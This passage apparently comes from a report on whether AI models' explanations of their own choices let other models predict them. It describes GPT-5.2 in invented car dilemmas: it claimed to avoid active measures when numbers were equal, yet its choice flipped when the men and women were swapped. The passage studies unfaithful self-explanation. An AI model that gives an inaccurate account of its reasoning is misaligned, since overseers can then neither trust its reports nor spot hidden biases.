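The explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer for between 6% and 15% of the pairs, depending on which model was explaining itself. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car drive on and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it made the car swerve. This contradiction is clear even though the dilemmas in that dataset are invented, which means that a neighbouring record is just another invented question.
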